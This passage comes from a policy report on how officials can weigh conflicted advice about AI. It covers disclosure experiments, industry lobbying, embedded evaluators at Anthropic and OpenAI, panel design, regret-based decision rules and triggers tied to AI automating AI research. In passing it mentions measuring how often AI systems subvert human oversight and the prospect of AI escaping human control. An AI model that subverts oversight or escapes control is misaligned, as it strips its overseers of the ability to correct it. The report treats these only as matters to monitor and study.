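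AI has had at least one similar episode. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems were not told, and the arrangement became public only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Anyone who used that score as evidence of fast progress needed to know about the arrangement, even though it doesn't show that OpenAI cheated.

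### When disclosure makes advice worse

The usual remedy is to make advisers declare their interests, but many don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that fewer than half of the papers with company ties disclosed them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticizes a well-known article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI firms.

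Even honest disclosure can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar. "Estimators" saw each jar for about ten seconds from a few feet away and earned more for accurate guesses. "Advisers" could examine it closely and then suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimator was accurate, and others if the estimator guessed high. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the average suggestions for jars that held $18.16 on average:

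| What advisers were paid for | Did estimators know? | Average suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses | Yes | $16.48 |
| High guesses | No | $20.16 |
| High guesses | Yes | $24.16 |

Disclosure raised the advice by $4, but estimators increased their discount by less than $2.50. They made larger errors and earned less than estimators who had been told nothing. Cain suggests that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been warned.

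Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Some advisers gained only if people picked the worse one. When these advisers recommended it, 52% of people agreed if the adviser didn't mention this interest and 81% agreed if the adviser disclosed it, although people said they trusted the advice less after disclosure. They felt that refusing would imply the adviser was corrupt, or that they ought to help the adviser. The effect was weaker if people learned of the interest from someone else, chose in private or had time to think. An official could therefore look up a company's interests before a meeting and decide only after its staff have left.

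Other experiments have found that disclosure reduces bias when people get feedback, can punish bad advisers or deal with a profession that has strong ethical norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that advisers' lies were unrealistically easy to spot in those experiments. Forecasts of AI in 2035 are more like the coin jars, because many answers are plausible and nobody will be able to prove an adviser wrong soon. But a company that advises a ministry every year has a reputation to protect, unlike students who meet once.

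Loewenstein and colleagues also found that people gave less weight to a biased adviser when they heard from an unbiased one at the same time. This seemed to work only if both advisers were labelled and the bias was obvious. The official should still require disclosure, and put an independent estimate next to the company's.

### How companies influence AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about how companies influence AI rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academics. These are opinions about how companies exert influence, and they don't measure how much influence companies have. If the 15 are right, an official should pay as much attention to which questions she is given as to how companies answer them. For example, she may receive five briefs on how AI could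 raise productivity but none on who would pay for a serious accident, because no funder commissioned one.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed US rules and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while one from a university or civil society group cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. These findings give little support to some researchers' suspicion that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Just 38 organisations, ten of them businesses, made over half of all self-citations.

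This is evidence against only one form of influence. Companies also lobby, testify and talk to journalists, and a comment can persuade a regulator without citing anything. Trade associations, which usually represent companies, cited legal sources at over three times the rate of businesses, so companies may be leaving the detailed arguments to them.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues report 249 examples of industry influence in 100 news articles, most often attempts to shape how people talk about AI or to get around existing laws. They want policymakers to treat regulatory capture as an emergency, though they acknowledge that they didn't try to measure how much of it occurs. Their count also depends on what journalists choose to cover.

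### Applying the same test to everyone else

Advisers outside companies can also have something to gain. Open Philanthropy, which funded both the economists' survey and the adversarial collaboration, has long worried about catastrophic risk from AI. It also published an influential model of how AI could speed up its own development, which Sarma and colleagues discuss. Their review had philanthropic funding too, although RAND states that donors do not influence its findings.

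There seems to be no study like Cochrane's that compares AI research funded by donors worried about AI with other research. The adversarial collaboration at least reported that the sceptics barely changed their views, which is not the result a worried funder would have hoped for. A donor with firm views is probably more likely to influence which questions researchers study, and who can make a career of studying them, than to change a result.

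Critics have interests as well. Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to set aside estimates of extinction risk, wrote a book called *AI Snake Oil*, so it would be embarrassing for them to say that AI works after all. A researcher known for warning about extinction would find it just as hard to say that the danger had passed. Declarations of interest rarely cover a reputation tied to past claims. Cain and Banker declare no conflicts of interest in an article that defends Cain's own experiments against his critics. They may well be right, but readers should know that the results they defend are Cain's.

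Governments want growth, and Birhane and colleagues report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. The official's own ministry also has an interest in forecasts of rapid growth, because they make a budget easier to balance.

Every adviser has interests, but an official can ask how likely each one would be to make a given statement if it were false. Suppose a company would call a safe model safe 95% of the time and a dangerous model safe 60% of the time. If she starts out thinking the model is 50% likely to be safe, hearing the company call it safe should raise that only to 61%. If the company calls it dangerous instead, her probability that it is dangerous should rise from 50% to 89%, because the company would call a safe model dangerous only 5% of the time.

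That assumes a warning is bad for business. A company that says "Our model is too dangerous to release" is also telling investors that the model is powerful. If the company would issue such a warning for 30% of safe models, the warning should raise her probability of danger only to 57%.

### Getting the knowledge without the conclusions

Laws can require companies to report facts that outsiders can interpret for themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation. At its September revenue, Anthropic earns that much in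 about eight minutes, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

Illinois SB 315 is also the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The scope of an audit depends on what the company was required to do. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that rules such as SB 53 call for risk assessments but mostly leave the methods undefined. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had followed its framework without learning whether the framework was any good.

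Auditors can also come to depend on the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen failed to correct or expose accounts in which Enron had overstated its profits by hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2000, many accounting firms were earning more from consulting than from audits, often from the same clients. Jackson and colleagues conclude that no organisation should both sell services to an AI developer and audit it.

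In late 2026 two companies let evaluators work inside them. Anthropic (October 2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI (November 2026) announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements of set scope with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

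These arrangements give outsiders far better evidence than a company's press releases do. But a reader can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result, so the evaluators should at least state how many redactions the company made and why. They should also state how long any delay lasted, because a finding about a new model may be of little use six months later. METR works inside both companies, and its estimate of progress at Anthropic has already changed several forecasts. If it reports the same thing about both companies, the official's evidence about them still depends on one evaluator's judgement.

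Embedded evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation found they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers also fear that the company's messages about the firings have discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

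Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because the evidence is private. Either way, some employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Jackson and colleagues suggest legal protection for people who disclose risks in good faith, and a neutral body to receive reports, as NASA does for aviation safety. Under their proposal, the public would see the main findings, but only trusted technical bodies would see details that could help an attacker. This would reduce the risk of misuse, but most people would have to take those bodies' word for the details.

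### Advice narrowed by appointment

A government can also get slanted advice by choosing advisers who agree with one another. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed panels of outside experts, later known as "Team B", to challenge the agency's estimates of Soviet strength. The agency probably needed a challenge, since in the 1960s it had repeatedly predicted too few Soviet missiles. But the panel on Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, consisted of people known for taking a darker view of the Soviet Union than the CIA did.

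The panel concluded that the CIA had underestimated the threat. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 of its new Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. When the panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way to detect submarines, it suggested that the navy might already be using one. In 1978 a Senate committee criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. A government could repeat this mistake by asking only worried researchers, or only sceptics, to challenge its view of AI.

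In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers known for doubting parts of the mainstream view to review climate science. On the day the department published their report, the Environmental Protection Agency cited it in a proposal to withdraw its finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. More than 85 scientists then wrote a detailed rebuttal. A minority view can be useful in a debate, but the department had commissioned only that view, and another agency was already using it to support a decision.

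In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on who should get which vaccines. He said the public had lost trust in the committee because of conflicts of interest. Within days he named eight replacements, several of them prominent critics of COVID vaccines or of vaccine policy. Such conflicts are a fair concern, but members can declare them and abstain from votes. Replacing everyone at once gave one politician control over the range of views on the committee.

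Since 1972, the Federal Advisory Committee Act has required committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and generally to meet in public and keep open records. The Act did not apply to Team B, because it exempts the CIA. Environmental groups used it to sue over the climate report, and the Energy Department disbanded the advisory group in September 2025. A judge ruled in January 2026 that the department had broken the law, but by then the report had been public for six months. The Act also did not stop the health secretary from dismissing the vaccine committee, and medical societies had to challenge the changes in court.

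The Act doesn't define "balanced", so that requirement is hard to enforce. A minister can claim that five sceptics balance a field that mostly disagrees with them. A judge can more easily decide whether a meeting was public than whether a panel is balanced. A government setting up an AI panel could add firmer rules, such as having several institutions nominate members, staggering their terms and allowing dismissal only for stated reasons. But these rules would also make it hard to replace members who fall behind the field or grow too close to a company.

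### Which designs work, and what do they cost?

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office answered to a board of six senators and six representatives, with equal numbers from each party. Its reports set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend one, so members of both parties could use them. But a full report often took more than a year, so a similar report on AI agents could be out of date by the time it was published. The balanced board also did not protect the office when control of Congress changed, and the new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995.

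Fiscal watchdogs such as the US Congressional Budget Office and the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility help hold their forecasters accountable by publishing regular reviews of their forecasting errors. An AI assessment body could do the same for its forecasts of benchmark scores, company revenue and employment. But forecasters may keep making errors even after publishing them. The UK office repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity growth that didn't come, and made another large cut to its forecast in November 2025. An official forecast can also crowd out other views, because people start to plan around it.

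Minority reports keep a disagreement visible after a group has agreed on its main text. In 2002 US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and it was right. Its dissent appeared in the classified report, but few members of Congress read that report in full, and the public version omitted the dissent. A summary of advice on AI should put any minority view next to the claim it disputes and state how many members hold it, because two determined dissenters can otherwise look like half the panel. These steps don't resolve Jonathan Van-Tam's worry about SAGE, that ministers who hear several views will simply pick one expert to believe.

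Assigning auditors at random means they don't depend on the companies they audit for repeat work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The researchers introduced these measures together, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to random assignment.

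Jackson and colleagues list random assignment as a priority for research on AI risk. Assigning evaluators to AI companies this way would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can test the most advanced models. A random draw could send a biology specialist to test hacking skills, and if only four evaluators were qualified, each company would soon get the same ones again. A government could draw evaluators at random within each speciality and pay them from a levy on all developers. Companies would have less influence over who tests them, but they would have to trust more outsiders with their secrets.

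Governments can rely less on outside experts by hiring their own, as Wei and colleagues recommend. In-house staff can rerun a company's test, notice a missing comparison and quickly explain what they found to a minister. But AI companies can pay much more, so many of these staff may come from the industry or expect to join it. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became an adviser to and shareholder in the AI company Mistral. Banning such moves for a year or two would reduce the temptation but also put off some good applicants. In-house experts also work for ministers who may want good news about growth, so they need the right to publish findings that a minister dislikes.

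An official who tries to include every camp may create false balance, giving two sides equal space when the evidence or the experts mostly favour one. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists agreed and disagreed with various claims. Some of them also read a comment from one economist on each side. These readers were worse at distinguishing claims that nearly all the economists accepted from claims that divided them, even though they had seen the numbers.

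Printing the numbers is therefore not enough, and for AI they are often missing or depend on whom the organisers invited. The official can decide claim by claim how much space to give each view. AI's quick improvement on software tasks is documented, so quoting a sceptic beside the figures would mislead her minister. But a brief on whether AI could cause human extinction by 2100 would mislead if it left out either side, because people who have studied the question for years still disagree.

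## How can a government act while the forecasts still conflict?

Governments usually agree on the most likely future and pick the policy that works best in it, but they can't do this when nobody agrees which future is most likely. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed a method called robust decision making for this situation. Analysts use a computer model to test each proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policies to fix those failures and test them again. They want a policy that does tolerably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best policy in any one of them. Water agencies in the American West have used the method to plan for droughts, because climate models disagree about future rainfall.

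### Three policies and three futures

A small example illustrates the logic and can be worked through by hand. Suppose the finance ministry can wait, leaving its retraining budget unchanged, set up a small scheme that it can expand later, or launch a large programme now. The table shows the net benefit of each policy, in millions of dollars, for different rates of AI progress. All the figures are invented.

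| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −10 | −100 |
| Expandable scheme | −20 | 20 | −30 |
| Large programme | −80 | 0 | 40 |

To find a policy's expected value, the official multiplies its figure for each future by that future's probability and adds the results. Suppose a cautious camp gives the three futures probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and a bold camp gives them 10%, 30% and 60%.

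| | Expected value, cautious camp | Expected value, bold camp |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −7.5 | −63 |
| Expandable scheme | −10.5 | −14 |
| Large programme | −54 | 16 |

The cautious camp would wait and the bold camp would launch the large programme. A minister who adopts either camp's probabilities gets a clear answer, but perhaps only by ignoring the other camp. The minister cannot tell from the −7.5 for waiting that waiting costs $100 million if progress is rapid.

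Expected value is more useful if the official asks how confident in a forecast she would have to be to choose each option. In this example, the expandable scheme has the highest expected value if she gives the bold camp between about a 6% and a 59% chance of being right. People who can't agree on an exact probability might still agree that it falls in that range.

Another rule uses no probabilities. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its result and the best result any policy would have had in that future. The official finds each policy's largest regret and picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

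| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 30 | 140 | 140 |
| Expandable scheme | 20 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Large programme | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

This rule also leads to the expandable scheme, but it would do so even if both camps were 95% sure that progress would be slow. If they gave moderate progress a 4% chance and rapid progress a 1% chance, waiting would be better by about $17 million on average.

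Advisers can also manipulate the regret rule by adding options. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth policy, a guaranteed public job for every displaced worker, with results of −200, −100 and 60. Its largest regret is 200, so nobody following the rule would choose it. But it raises the best possible result under rapid progress from 40 to 60, which raises the expandable scheme's largest regret to 90. The large programme's largest regret is still 80, so it becomes the best choice under the rule. An official who uses the rule should check whether the answer changes when she removes options that nobody would choose.

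Lempert's method goes further than either rule because analysts also use it to improve the options. The expandable scheme does worst if progress is rapid, perhaps because it cannot grow fast enough. Suppose the legislature approved the expansion money in advance, and this cost $5 million in every future but improved the scheme's result under rapid progress by $40 million. The scheme's results would become −25, 15 and 5, and its largest regret would fall from 70 to 35.

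The test is less reliable if the list leaves out important futures. In half of their published rounds, the COVID scenario modellers left out the variants that later became dominant. The official could start from a published set written for policymakers, such as the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), and then ask each camp which future is missing.

### Plans that change with the evidence

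The improved scheme works only if the ministry can tell in time that progress is rapid. Flood planners in London have a similar problem. The Thames Barrier has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s, but nobody knows when the sea will have risen too far for it. The UK government approved the Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012. Under the plan, the agency maintains and raises existing defences, which makes sense whichever forecast is right, and keeps several later options open, including a new barrier. It monitors sea level, the condition of the defences and other indicators, and revises the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

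A plan of this kind has to allow for the time it takes to act. Suppose the present defences can cope with a one-metre rise and a new barrier takes 30 years to plan and build. The government has to decide on the barrier by the time the sea has risen 76 cm if it is rising by 8 mm a year, or 55 cm if it is rising by 15 mm a year.

The same reasoning gives more alarming results for AI. Suppose a government wants an experienced testing team in place before AI can manage 160-hour tasks, and building the team takes 18 months. If task length doubles every seven months, it grows almost sixfold in that time, so hiring has to begin when AI can manage 27-hour tasks. If it doubles every four months, hiring has to begin when AI can manage tasks of about seven hours.

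Sarma and colleagues recommend plans of this type for AI. They note that military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They want officials likewise to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of arguing about a date. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance of happening cannot tell whether her decision would change that chance. For the retraining budget, she could ask how many clerical workers will have been out of work for six months by the end of 2028 if the scheme expands, and how many if it does not.

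Sarma and colleagues would time each kind of policy differently. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, even before its release, while support for research should continue whatever the forecasts say. Governments can wait for visible effects on jobs before helping workers, but should prepare the means of delivering that help earlier, because new benefits and retraining capacity take years of legislation and administration. That delay is an argument for something like the expandable scheme. Sarma and colleagues add that very fast automation could overwhelm retraining altogether if no comparable new jobs appeared.

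They also want governments to name triggers, observable events that start an agreed review or action. Their examples include AI completing software projects that take several weeks and AI systems "substantially" automating more than 50% of AI research. Either would require planners to revise the assumptions behind later dates. Yet Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little each time. They think people will dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and that nobody can foresee the right response. A trigger that starts a review avoids most of these problems, but a government can also use a review to delay action.

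### Has AI automated half of AI research?

Three leading companies published figures in late 2026 that could settle whether AI has reached RAND's 50% threshold. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the hours that AI agents and people work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's later estimates of how often agents finish a task without help. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 research tasks from its July records and had its own model, Claude, rate how far AI had automated each, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports Google DeepMind's figure, which covers changes to code.

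| Measure | Figure | Above half? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: work in which AI at least collaborates, August | over 90% | Yes |
| OpenAI: agents' share of all hours worked, mid-August | 76% | Yes |
| OpenAI: tasks of two to four hours that agents finish unaided, October | 46% | Nearly |
| OpenAI: tasks of four to eight hours that agents finish unaided, October | 35% | No |
| Anthropic: work that AI leads, August | 26% | No |
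| Google DeepMind: code changes that no human steered or contributed to, October | about 12% | No |
| Anthropic: work that AI does entirely alone, August | 0% | No |

The 76% comes from OpenAI's finding that its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. An agent may achieve much less in an hour than a person does, so the 76% probably overstates how much of the research agents do. The success rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and they range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Little of what agents produce at OpenAI is high-level planning, so a company could automate most of its tasks while people still made the most important decisions.

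An official could therefore report that AI had passed the threshold long ago or was nowhere near it, and cite a real figure either way. The figures also change quickly. Anthropic's rose from below 1% in February to 26%, and OpenAI's rose from 23% in March to 46%. If the ministry checked only once a year, it could find out many months late that AI had passed the threshold.

Even an agreed figure would not show that AI was improving faster, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, companies may need more automation just to keep up their present pace. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is closer to what the official wants to know. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

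### What a trigger needs

Someone first has to define the event. Epoch AI has proposed a standard list of the tasks in AI research. OpenAI has used Epoch's categories of work, and Anthropic has used its levels of automation. A government could combine the two and ask every company what share of the work in each category AI leads.

A company should not be the only judge of whether it has crossed its own threshold. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of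 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. An official who had read only the public version would not have known how close the company was to that threshold.

Outside evaluators don't fully solve this problem. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. A government that relies on a trigger should insist that evaluators be free to publish at least their main conclusions, so that a company can't conceal that it has crossed the line when it keeps its methods secret.

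Officials should also use more than one measure, because companies can more easily game a single one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers spend their time, what share of the research budget goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert human oversight. Companies now supply nearly all such information, through what *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a workshop of specialists, calls "patchy, voluntary releases." OpenAI itself says the law should require companies to track their progress publicly.

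A government needs to plan its response as carefully as the threshold that triggers it. On 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and under its own rules it restricted where staff could run the model. Over the next week, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models in one kind of training fell by 59%, but the amount for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. The response may have made Astra safer, but it hardly reduced the total computing power in use. A government that limits one type of model should expect companies to shift computing power to others.

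The official could write her own trigger into the January budget:

"If independent evaluators find that AI leads more than half of the research work at at least two of the three largest developers, the ministry will release a $20 million reserve to the testing team within 30 days and review the retraining budget within 90 days. If fewer than two of these developers have given evaluators access by 30 June, the ministry will act as if the threshold had been crossed."

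The last sentence stops companies from delaying the response by withholding evidence. It also means the ministry may spend the money when nothing has changed, so such a provision suits a modest response, such as hiring testers, but would be hard to defend if the response were a ban.

### How much evidence should a policy need?

A law could oblige companies to provide the evidence, but people disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it passes such a law. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before they adopt "highly committal" policies.

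In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that demanding evidence can keep governments from getting it. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers tend to study harms that are easy to measure. Past success can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. The paper quotes a former head of research at a tobacco company, who later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, because by the 1960s scientists had strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, while there is little evidence for some AI risks.

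More usefully, Casper and his co-authors distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a law on nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to pass process rules sooner. They list 15 goals for process rules, including registering advanced models, reporting incidents, documenting how to shut a system down, and protecting whistleblowers. They also argue that without a duty to keep records, companies have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn them that an opponent could use the documents in court.

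The researchers who called for evidence-based policy accept much of this. Their 2024 article also called for a registry, testing, incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and his co-authors complain that it gave regulators no particular role in these. In 2025, a slightly larger group led by Bommasani published a new version in *Science*. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* argues that policy should help produce evidence faster as well as respond to it, so the two groups disagree little about reporting duties.

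Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote both articles, takes a firmer position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay he wrote with Sayash Kapoor. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. For example, a government could help hospitals fix security flaws in their software, which would protect them against human hackers as well as AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. But they oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted developers, because they think this would concentrate power and make society more fragile. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might answer that society can't recover from some harms.

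California has since roughly followed the approach these writers agree on. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules. Such rules do have drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues warn that the cost of complying with badly designed rules favours large companies over start-ups, although Casper and his co-authors call the downside of registration "practically negligible". There is also some truth in the objection that reporting duties lead to stricter rules. Casper and his co-authors reply that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, which is what people who ask for evidence-based policy should want. An official can reduce the cost of compliance by applying the duties only to the largest developers, as New York does.

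### When no option does tolerably well

Reporting duties and small, expandable schemes are fairly easy to defend because they cost little if they turn out to be unnecessary. Some other measures have no cheap version. Suppose a two-year halt to training larger models would cost the world $1 trillion but prevent a $100 trillion catastrophe if one were coming. The largest regret would be $1 trillion from halting and $99 trillion from carrying on. Under the regret rule, a government would therefore halt even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Opponents of a halt could reverse that result by adding a future in which a less careful country uses the two years to build dangerous AI first.

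In expected value, the halt does more good than harm if the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, whose final estimates were 20% and 0.12%, would disagree about whether to halt. A compromise, such as one country stopping only its own companies, could be worse than either choice, because that country would bear much of the loss and might reduce the risk very little.

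Waiting for a trigger fails if the danger arrives faster than the government can respond. Sarma and colleagues admit that if AGI comes within a few years, events could overtake most of the preparations they recommend. They conclude that governments should start immediately on whatever they can finish quickly. That is sensible advice about testing teams and emergency plans, but it doesn't help a minister decide whether to halt an industry.

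A government can give a late decision a better chance of working by preparing the power to act before it decides whether to use it. It could pass a law that allows a temporary halt, plan how inspectors would check compliance, and negotiate with other countries about halting together. These preparations would cost far less than a halt. But they would also give companies a reason to train their largest models before the government used the power, and they would be worthless if the warning came only after a dangerous system was running.
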